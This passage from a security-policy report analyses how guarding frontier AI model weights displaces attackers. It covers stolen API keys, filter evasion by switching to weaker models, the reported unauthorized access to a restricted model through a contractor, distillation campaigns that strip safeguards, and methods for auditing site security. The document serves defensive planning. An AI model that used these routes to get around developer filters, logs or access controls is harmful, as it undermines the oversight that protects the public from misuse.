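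Interviews with people the police had arrested help explain why so few moved. Only three prostitutes and six people from the drug area said they had moved. Dealers feared that rivals would kill them if they sold on someone else's territory, and prostitutes felt safer where they knew people who could help. But changing methods was fairly common among offenders. For example, some prostitutes arranged meetings with clients in advance so they didn't have to wait on the street.

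These reasons for staying put hardly apply to people who steal weights. A hacker has no territory to defend, and a gang planning a break-in probably doesn't live near the data centre. The finding that offenders changed their methods is more relevant. Weisburd and colleagues also had no separate comparison areas, and they dropped a planned third site, chosen for its burglaries, because the police didn't carry out the plan there consistently. That site would have been the most similar to a target for thieves.

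### Bogotá

A much larger experiment gave less reassuring results. In 2016, Bogotá's city government and researchers randomly assigned 1,919 streets to get extra police patrols, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that for eight months, 756 of these streets got about 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The researchers also tracked reported crime on tens of thousands of nearby streets.

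Extra patrols reduced reported crime by about 0.098 crimes per street, or 13 per cent, for a total of 74 fewer crimes over the eight months. Streets within 250 metres had about 0.017 more crimes each, but there were 52,095 of them, so the total increase was about 872. After including the effects of lighting and cleaning, Blattman and colleagues estimated that the programme added 813 crimes, or 2 per cent of the city's total.

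Property crime accounted for the increase, rising by an estimated 990 crimes while violent crime fell by 177. One explanation is that a thief deterred from one street still needs money and can steal on the next, whereas someone who misses the chance to start a fight may calm down. Blattman and colleagues cite similar results from Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and from India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid checkpoints.

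None of the Bogotá totals is statistically significant. The 90 per cent confidence interval for all crime runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more, and the estimated displacement disappeared under a different measure of exposure to nearby patrols. The experiment gives better evidence that the programme had no large overall benefit than that it displaced crime. In the published version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 per cent.

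Arrests may explain part of the difference between the two cities. In Jersey City, police and prosecutors took some offenders off the streets for long periods, and those people couldn't commit crimes elsewhere. In Bogotá, the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, so anyone they deterred was free to go to another area. A developer whose guards only scare a gang away should expect more displacement than one whose guards hold the gang until the police arrive.

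### Why thinly spread displacement is hard to see

An increase of 0.017 crimes per street over eight months would add fewer than two crimes across 100 nearby streets. Reported crime in Bogotá averaged roughly 0.3 per street over the period, so those streets would have had about 30 crimes anyway, and chance could easily change that number by five or six. Researchers watching those streets would almost certainly report no displacement, even though the extra crimes across the whole city might outnumber the crimes the patrols prevented.

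Most earlier studies of extra patrols were small. Blattman and colleagues report that the median study had fewer than 30 high-crime places in each group, and that some looked for effects only one or two blocks away. They also doubt 13 earlier estimates of effects on neighbouring areas. Chance alone would produce eight of these less than once in 1,000 times, a level of statistical significance that even the Bogotá experiment never reached. The dispute over whether police posts in Buenos Aires prevented car theft also depended on whether thieves had moved a few blocks away.

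Displacement from a data centre would be even harder to measure. An attacker who gives up on a break-in might spend the next six months sending phishing emails to employees of several companies, none of which would connect the emails with the data centre's new fence. A developer that monitors only the perimeter of a strengthened site would miss this kind of displacement, but it can at least compare its records of suspicious logins, approaches to staff and attempts at other sites from before and after the work. An increase wouldn't prove that attackers had moved.

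### Metal detectors and embassies

Unlike a shoplifter, who can stop without giving up much else, a terrorist group still has its cause when a particular attack becomes too difficult. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how such groups responded to new defences. They took quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and modelled several kinds of attack together to see whether one kind rose as another fell.

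After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade attacks (in which terrorists seize a building and hold the people inside hostage) rose. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade attacks in the long run but increased assassinations. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that these shifts occurred because terrorists took hostages at less protected places and killed officials and soldiers outside the fortified compounds.

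Fewer hijackings didn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because a hijacker may take 200 hostages and release them all, while a successful assassination always kills someone. Enders and Sandler also found that terrorists had switched from small bombs to larger, deadlier ones, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found the same shift from hijackings to other hostage-taking. But two of its three authors also wrote the 1993 paper, so it provides little independent confirmation. Airports also didn't get metal detectors at random, and kidnappings might have risen in those years for political reasons.

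Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the introduction of metal detectors and disputed the idea that terrorists inevitably switch to another kind of attack. They argue that whether they do depends on the specific features of each attack, and that security measures can also reduce attacks on targets they weren't meant to protect. In Enders and Sandler's own results, for example, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. According to a summary of a systematic review by Public Safety Canada, a government department, metal detectors reduce hijackings, but displacement only "may" follow. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

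The size of the embassy effect is uncertain, but it is still a useful warning for developers that fortifying a building can move the danger to its staff once they leave work. The few custodians who can unlock the weights would be obvious targets for kidnapping or threats. The two-person rule helps protect them because a gang would have to coerce two people at once, but only if the gang knows about the rule. A developer can safely publicize the rule without naming the custodians.

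### Who is most likely to switch

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other crimes they know how to commit, and whether suitable targets are available. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to switch than opportunists or people acting on emotion. Someone who would steal a laptop through an open door may walk past if the door is locked. A group that has spent six months and $500,000 preparing to steal a model is more likely to look for another way in.

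Committed groups don't always find another target when one is guarded. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime there fell without an apparent rise in bank robberies or other robberies. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and there was no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. These offenders wanted money, so a motive alone doesn't guarantee that offenders will switch to another crime.

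Limited skills also make it harder for committed attackers to switch methods. A burglar can't become an expert hacker in a week, and a hacker may not know how to bribe a technician. But a group with money can hire the skills it lacks, and RAND's strongest non-state tier includes groups with ten specialists and $1 million. For such a group, switching mostly adds delay and expense. The delay still helps if it gives the developer time to notice a failed attempt and close the next route.

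### Choosing between four routes

A simple model shows how displacement affects the value of protection. Suppose an attacker compares four access routes and picks the one with the highest score. A route's score is the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding, minus the money, effort and risk of prison involved. All the numbers are invented, and harm to society is measured on a separate scale from the attacker's gains.

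| Route | Chance of success | Value to attacker | Cost | Attacker's payoff | Harm if successful | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights from a site | 0.4 | 100 | 15 | 25 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Bribe an insider to copy them | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Hijack a customer's account | 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 19 | 100 | 80 |
| Download a public model | 1 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 40 | 40 |

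The attacker first plans a theft from the site, which has a payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 15, or 25. The developer then adds guards and barriers that reduce the chance of success to 0.1. The payoff from theft falls to 0.1 × 100 − 15, or −5, so the attacker drops the plan. Bribing an insider still has a payoff of 20, so the attacker loses only 5 by switching to bribery, even though the payoff from theft fell by 30.

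Suppose the developer also reduces the insider's chance of success to 0.1, and then the chance of hijacking an account to 0.2. The insider route is then worth 0 to the attacker, and hijacking an account is worth 1.

| Routes the developer has closed | Attacker's best remaining route | Attacker's payoff | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Theft from the site | 25 | 400 |
| Site | Bribed insider | 20 | 300 |
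| Site and insider | Hijacked account | 19 | 80 |
| Site, insider and account | Public model | 17 | 40 |

Closing all three routes reduces the attacker's payoff by only 8, or 32 per cent, but it reduces the expected harm by 90 per cent. These reductions can differ this much because the attacker doesn't count the damage to other people. A company can shut a hijacked account once it notices the misuse, but nobody can take back stolen weights, so an attacker who finds the account almost as useful as the weights may be far less dangerous with it.

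The developer can't close the fourth route, because copies of a public model are already on too many computers. Protection elsewhere therefore can't reduce the attacker's payoff below 17, the payoff from downloading a copy. If someone publishes a better model that is worth 30 to the attacker, the payoff from downloading it is 27. The attacker would then choose it even if the site had its original, weaker protection, so the guards would not change what this attacker does. Expected harm would depend on what the new public model can do.

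The order in which a developer closes the routes also matters. If it protects against bribery first, the attacker still breaks into the site, and expected harm stays at 400. If it protects the site first, adding the same protection against bribery reduces expected harm from 300 to 80. An audit that examined each measure separately could wrongly conclude that the protection against bribery was useless.

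### Attackers with different aims

The four payoffs describe one imaginary attacker, and others would respond differently. An opportunist might have a legal job or an easier crime worth 22. That person would attack the unprotected site for 25 but give up once the best remaining route was worth 20. Committed attackers are more likely to switch because they have no such alternative, or don't value it.

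An idealist who wants to publish the weights gains nothing from a hijacked account, which provides no weights to publish, or from a model that is already public. Once the developer has blocked theft through the site and through insiders, the idealist has no worthwhile route left. Such an attacker may be extremely persistent in trying new ways to get the weights and still be easier to stop than a fraudster, who can use almost any model that answers questions.

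For a terrorist who wants help with a weapon, the effect of protecting frontier models depends on whether a public model is good enough. If it is, protecting better models won't stop the attack. If only a frontier model would help, the public model is almost useless to the terrorist as a substitute.

The model also assumes that the attacker knows each route's chance of success. Suppose the developer strengthens the site in secret. The attacker still believes that a theft has a 0.4 chance of success and tries it, although the real chance is 0.1. Expected harm is 100, compared with 300 if the attacker had learned of the new guards and bribed an insider instead. Once the developer has also closed the insider route, secrecy is worse. An attacker who knows about both measures hijacks an account, with an expected harm of 80, while one who doesn't know still attacks the site, with an expected harm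 of 100. Visible guards therefore do more good after the developer has dealt with the other routes attackers might switch to.

### Dividing protection between routes

Economists and political scientists model the same problem as a game. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government chooses its defences first and terrorists then choose their attacks. Defensive measures make an attack harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. Offensive measures capture terrorists or destroy their resources, which can affect every route of attack at once. A developer can't take offensive measures itself, but it can give the police enough evidence to arrest a gang, which would have fewer other routes of attack from prison.

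Robert Powell, a political scientist, studied how a defender should divide a limited budget when attackers can see where it goes. In the basic version of his model, the defender protects the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one, then protects both together until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. Spending more on a target that attackers have abandoned wastes money while a more attractive one remains.

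In the example, the theft is worth less to the attacker than the public model once its chance of success falls below 0.32. The threshold is 0.27 for the bribe and about 0.73 for the hijacked account. Three small improvements would therefore move this attacker to the public model and reduce expected harm to 40, while the much larger improvement of cutting the chance of success at the site alone to 0.1 would leave expected harm at 300.

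Such fine adjustment works only if the developer knows what the attacker wants. The risk analyst Vicki Bier and her colleagues studied defenders who don't know how attackers value their targets. Suppose the developer has cut the three chances to 0.31, 0.26 and 0.72, but an attacker values the weights at 150 instead of 100. Breaking into the site is then worth 0.31 × 150 − 15, or 31.5, more than any other route, and expected harm rises from 40 to 310. With the stronger protection used earlier, at 0.1 for both the site and the insider, the same attacker would get 0 from a break-in and 5 from a bribe, and would still prefer the public model.

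A developer that can't estimate attackers' motives should therefore leave a wide safety margin on the routes that lead to the weights, where success does the most harm. It should also look for measures that block several routes at once. Suppose the drives can be read only with a key that two custodians must release together. Stolen drives are then unreadable without the key, and a bribed custodian can't act alone. If this halves the chance of success for both the break-in and the bribe, each of those routes has a payoff of 5 for the attacker, who turns to the hijacked account instead. Expected harm falls from 400 to 80, compared with 300 for the guards and barriers that closed only the site.

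## The access routes that remain open

Without going near a guarded building, an attacker can rent chips, take over a customer's account, get in through a partner company, train another model to imitate a model's answers, or download a model that its developer has published. None of these routes gives an attacker everything that stolen weights would, which is permanent use of the newest abilities without the developer's filters and logs.

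| Route | What the attacker gets | What is missing | Main cost | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Computing power | A model to run | Tens of dollars an hour | Cloud companies and governments |
| Hijacking an account | Use of a commercial model | Permanence, and freedom from filters | A stolen login | The account's owner and the developer |
| Going through a partner | Use of a restricted model | Permanence, and usually the weights | A helpful insider or a stolen login | The partner and the developer |
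| Distillation | An imitation of the model | Some of its abilities | Many answers, plus chips and engineers | The developer, in part |
| Downloading a published model | Complete weights | The newest abilities | Hardware to run it | Its publisher, before release |

### Renting chips

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so someone with a copy of a model doesn't need to own a server. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour. An attacker with $10,000, the budget RAND gives its second tier of attackers, could run a 2-terabyte model on it for 250 hours, or about ten days. Buying the server for $550,000 would be cheaper than renting only after 19 months of continuous use.

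A cloud company knows how a customer paid and can cut off the customer's server within minutes. But it usually doesn't know what the customer is running, and many businesses would leave if it looked. Confidential computing, which can hide a developer's weights from the cloud company, would hide a stolen model just as well.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Unless such a rule takes effect, each company largely decides for itself how closely to check its customers.

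Even the full proposal would have done little about the misuse of finished models. It covered foreign customers, so an American criminal could still have rented chips, and its reporting requirement applied to training, not to running models. A rule about large training runs can apply only above thousands of chips and so affect few customers, but a rule about running a stolen model would have to apply to anyone renting even a single server, including universities, start-ups and film studios.

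Criminals can also get through identity checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated the process of passing identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces and kept the verified accounts for later use. Verifying chip locations wouldn't prevent misuse of rented chips, because they stay at their authorized location.

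There is little public evidence of anyone renting AI chips to misuse a stolen model, perhaps because so few have been stolen. Criminals do use ordinary cloud servers. Anthropic found that a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters had used ten Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys.

### Hijacked accounts

Each request that a program sends to a commercial model includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Anthropic points out that criminals can also resell a stolen key or use it to hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

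In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as members of a network it accused of using stolen customer logins to reach its AI services and reselling the access. In two of Anthropic's cases from 2026, such access lasted for weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

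These cases can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is, because they come from one developer, which can only describe the misuse it noticed. The hacktivist deliberately mixed the stolen traffic with the owners' own to make it harder to detect. A hijacker who adds 2 per cent to a large company's bill may go unnoticed until the key expires.

Attackers can buy access that runs on stolen keys. Brokers sell the keys to resellers, who offer cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic describes one that advertised discounted access to its model Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole customers' logins to sell to other resellers.

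A hijacked account is more limited than stolen weights, mainly because the developer's filters still apply and an ordinary account doesn't include models offered only to selected partners. In one case, a researcher outside the United States was working to make bird flu better adapted to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help.

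Filters are less useful when the same request could come from a drug developer or a poisoner. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins with mostly therapeutic aims, and the filter let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

Account owners can do the most to stop hijacking. They can keep keys out of published code and apps, replace them regularly and set spending limits. Developers can make keys expire, or accept them only from the customer's own network. Banning an account helps less if its user can easily open another. Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

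### Partners and the Mythos Preview case

A programme for trusted users limits access to a few dozen known organisations instead of thousands of unknown customers, but outsiders can still get in through those organisations' staff, contractors or passwords. In April 2026, a group of hobbyists reportedly reached one of the world's most restricted models this way.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its skill at cyber attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by the next morning. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so they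 could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and an unnamed source. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported.

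| Question | What Anthropic said | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get in? | It was investigating a report that they had, through a vendor's environment | Yes, a handful of people |
| When? | No confirmation | On announcement day, and regularly afterwards |
| How? | No confirmation | With a contractor's help and a guess about the model's online location |
| What did they do? | No confirmation | Harmless tasks, such as building simple websites |
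| How far did they get? | No evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its core systems | They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models |

The forum was a Discord channel whose members collected information about unreleased models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps developers train AI. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes the contractor's login more than the guess. Either way, the group seems to have combined an insider's access with data that other hackers had stolen.

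Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's source as saying that the group wasn't using Mythos for cybersecurity. The group may have held back out of caution as much as good intentions. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggests that it stuck to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and shut it out.

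The news site VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. The investigation's outcome does not appear to be public. In September, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. This is consistent with the account of harmless websites, but doesn't show how the group got in or when its access ended.

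By every account, the group could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so it couldn't publish Mythos, retrain it to remove its refusals, or keep using it after Anthropic closed the access. But the group had two weeks with a model that can produce a working attack overnight, and closing the access wouldn't delete any outputs the group had saved. A criminal group with the same access could have done lasting damage without the weights.

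David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". If 50 organisations each had an independent 2 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but a leak to hobbyists through one contractor is weak evidence for that.

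The Russian-speaking criminal described above had no such contact and was less successful. This person, who had previously attacked hotel booking companies, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over keys to several developers' models. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen different approaches all failed.

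*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines a related group of outsiders, the organisations that test models for developers. The Google-supported project drew on 39 experts. The paper lists seven kinds of risk, from theft of the model to access that continues after it should end, and assigns each countermeasure to the developer, the tester or both. It recommends giving each tester only the access that the test requires, and only for a limited time.

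The same principles would have helped with Mythos. A developer can give each partner separate logins that work only from approved machines, keep its own record of every request, and end any access that nobody renews. It should also assume that outsiders will discover the model's address, and make sure the address alone doesn't let them in.

### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights, by asking the model many questions.

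In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of asking Claude more than 16 million questions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* reports that OpenAI had made a similar accusation about ChatGPT the week before, in a memo to a congressional committee. In September, Anthropic described new campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them.

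| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two relied on intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

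If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens at $25 per million, Alibaba's campaign would have cost about $3.8 million at full price. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost far more to train, at nearly $200 million, although Alibaba also needed chips, engineers and a model of its own to improve. The answers would total roughly 680 gigabytes of text. That is nearly seven times the yearly output allowed for a 2-terabyte model under RAND's 5 per cent limit, but that limit is too tight for a popular service.

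Terrorists and hobbyists are unlikely to run a campaign on this scale. Distillation matters for them mainly because several of these companies publish weights, so abilities taken from a closed model can end up in one that anyone can download. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. In its experiments, such a model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when its training answers contained little about those subjects. A small group might also try to improve a published model in one narrow area, which would take fewer answers and be harder to notice.

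Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for export controls. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request details and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence. It is also uncertain how much distillation helps. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Moonshot's model clearly learned from Claude, but that this falls far short of explaining its abilities, which owe a lot to its size.

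Only the developer, with help from cloud companies and payment firms, can limit distillation. Anthropic looks for accounts that act together, demands proof of identity from suspicious ones, and shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. In one test, a company sent more than 12,000 requests to try to extract the full reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

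### Published models

A published, or open-weight, model gives an attacker everything stolen weights would except the newest abilities. Nobody logs its use, and users can train away its refusals. A developer can decide not to release a model, or can remove dangerous material from its training data beforehand, but can't recall copies once the model is published.

Published models are free to download, but running the largest ones isn't cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That fits on one eight-chip server of the kind that costs $550,000 to buy, or about $40 an hour to rent at the assumed price. A group can therefore run a published model on rented chips without stealing either.

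Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models had the same scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from December 2026, and gives separate lags for two models.

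| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

CAISI, an American government centre, is the main dissenter. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and thought the gap was growing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspects a political motive and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

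In AISI's results, GLM-5.2's lag behind the Claude models depends heavily on the test. On 70 separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI has less confidence in the second result because it ran fewer of these simulations. But committing a serious crime is probably more like the long attack than the separate tasks, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

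These comparisons also start from a closed model's release date, but developers have models before they release them and sometimes keep them restricted for months. Someone who stole an unreleased model's weights could therefore be further ahead of the public than any of these estimates suggests.

### How much time guarding buys

One reading of these numbers is that guarding weights achieves little. A developer might spend heavily on locks, guards and vetting to keep a model away from criminals, who can then download a comparable one a few months later without risking prison.

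But publicly available models lag the frontier by several months only because most developers have kept their weights private. If thieves published every frontier model on the day it came out, there would be no lag. Protecting weights delays public access to each new model, so the lag will last as long as developers keep doing it.

Those months are useful if defenders act in them. Suppose that each month software companies fix half of the remaining flaws that a new model can find. A sixteenth of the flaws would be left after four months, and fewer than one in 200 after eight. Mozilla did something like this with a preview of Mythos, using it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A similar public model can no longer exploit those flaws in updated copies of Firefox. The same delay would help much less with power grids and engineered viruses, because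 defenders need more time there than the delay gives them.

A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in ability when progress speeds up. thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought the lag had shrunk but that "the months are denser now". If developers now make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year, a six-month lag leaves the same gap in ability as a one-year lag did before.

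The average lag between closed and published models is a poor guide to the most dangerous abilities. General tests mostly measure skills such as programming, mathematics and reasoning, and a published model can match a closed one on those while being much less help with making a biological weapon. If no public model can guide a novice through making one, theft of a closed model could make that ability public for the first time. Even a few months' delay would give governments time to persuade publishers to hold back a similar model, though they might not agree.

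Strong protection is therefore most justified for a developer's newest models and for any model whose dangerous abilities no published model has matched. The case is weaker for Opus 4.6, because once GLM-5.2 had caught up with it on individual cyber tasks, a criminal who wanted help with those tasks had little reason to steal it. When a published model has caught up with an old model in this way, the developer could reasonably relax some controls on the old one, after checking biology and other dangerous fields separately.

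### Whether attackers have switched

The existence of these routes doesn't show that guards drove anyone to use them. People who steal API keys want free computing power and cover, and nothing suggests that they considered breaking into a data centre first. The Mythos group was already collecting information about unreleased models. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the criminal who moved from hotel bookings to AI companies did so because of better security at hotels.

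Anthropic saw attackers switch between online routes. When it banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. A service for life-science researchers began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Zhipu's employees said they chose those two models because the safeguards seemed weaker.

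These are clear cases of displacement, but filters and bans caused it rather than walls or guards. The companies and research services involved also have staff and money, so a lone hacker may react differently. To test the effect of guards, several developers would have to pool their records from before and after one of them strengthened a site.

Zhipu's switch did limited harm to Anthropic, since the distillers took answers from an older model instead of its best one. The other developer was worse off because they had moved on to its leading model. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of these campaigns with other developers and cloud companies, so the next target has a chance to recognise the same people.

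## Testing the protection and deciding whether it is enough

Before a developer moves weights into a data centre, one named executive should have to approve the site's protection in writing. That executive may know little about locks or networks, and hears about the site mainly from the people who run it. RAND warns against leaving decisions about protection entirely to the company, because one security team's unusual view of the risks can affect people far outside the company. The executive needs results from testers who don't report to the head of security.

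### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

A document audit costs the least. Auditors read the site's rules, guard contracts and floor plans, then compare a sample of records with them. They might pick 20 people who left last year and check how soon each badge stopped working. An audit can show that rules exist and that staff keep the required records, but not that a guard would respond to an intrusion. The Foundation for American Innovation wants developers to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so auditors should ask for that definition first. They should also interview night-shift staff in private. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

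The next test is to count the chips and the copies of the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. They have treaties between states in mind, but a developer could do the same today. Counting copies of the weights means looking for files that shouldn't exist, though it can't reveal copies that have already left the building. Staff can search for the original's digital fingerprint, but a compressed or retrained version has a different one, so they should also explain every unfamiliar file above a certain size, perhaps 50 gigabytes.

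In an unannounced entry test, a tester the guards don't know tries to get in, perhaps by dressing as a cleaner or following an employee through a door. Only a few managers know about the test. The tester carries a letter of authorisation, which guards should confirm by calling a number they already have, since a real intruder could forge the letter. Testers can also leave a harmless device behind to see how long regular searches take to find it. If the tester gets in, the developer has found a weakness it can fix, but it learns less from a failed attempt, because a real intruder may be more skilled or have a better story.

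Testers set off a real sensor and measure how long it takes for enough guards to reach the right door. They have to start timing at the alarm, because the control room may spend two minutes deciding whether it is genuine. They should repeat the test at night, at shift changes and during a second alarm elsewhere. They also need to measure how long the barriers would delay intruders, for example by having a contractor break through a spare door of the same model. Comparing the two times shows whether the guards would arrive before the intruders finished, but not whether the guards would defeat them.

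In an insider exercise, the developer has a volunteer employee with access break a security rule. The volunteer might ask to borrow a colleague's badge, request a copy of the weights without a valid reason (a dummy file replaces the real weights), or try to carry a marked drive past the exit search. The exercise shows whether colleagues and software detect the violation. It can't show how many employees would steal, because the volunteer has no motive and nothing to fear. Managers should use the results to correct procedures rather than to punish staff who were fooled, because staff who expect punishment will hide it the next time.

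A full mock attack tests all the protections together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs such exercises at nuclear power plants at least once every three years. A trained team plays the attackers, and both sides use weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets. Plants know the date in advance, partly because other guards have to protect the plant during the exercise. The guards being tested may therefore perform better than they would on an ordinary night. Safety rules also make the attackers slower and more cautious than real ones. Most data centres don't need a simulated gun battle and would learn more from an exercise in which one team tries to enter the building while another tries to disable its alarms through the network, with an insider helping both.

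### Why quiet years prove little

Executives often hear that a site has never had a break-in. Suppose a company has run ten sites for three years each, or 30 site-years, without one. If the chance of a break-in were 10 per cent per site per year, the chance of this record would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. A rate much above 10 per cent is therefore hard to believe, but any lower rate is consistent with the record. At 10 per cent, a company with ten sites should expect about one break-in a year.

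Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest yearly break-in rate compatible with *n* site-years without a break-in is about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the chance of a break-in per site-year, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. The same arithmetic applies to tests.

| Site-years without a break-in, or entry tests without a success | Highest compatible rate, exact | Rule of three |
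|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Even these limits are optimistic. They are based only on the break-ins that someone noticed, so if the company notices half of them, the limit after 30 quiet site-years is 20 per cent. A quiet record is also no evidence that the locks work if nobody tried them. And a site that stored ordinary business data for ten years attracts different people once it holds a frontier model, so its earlier record is a weaker guide to the risk.

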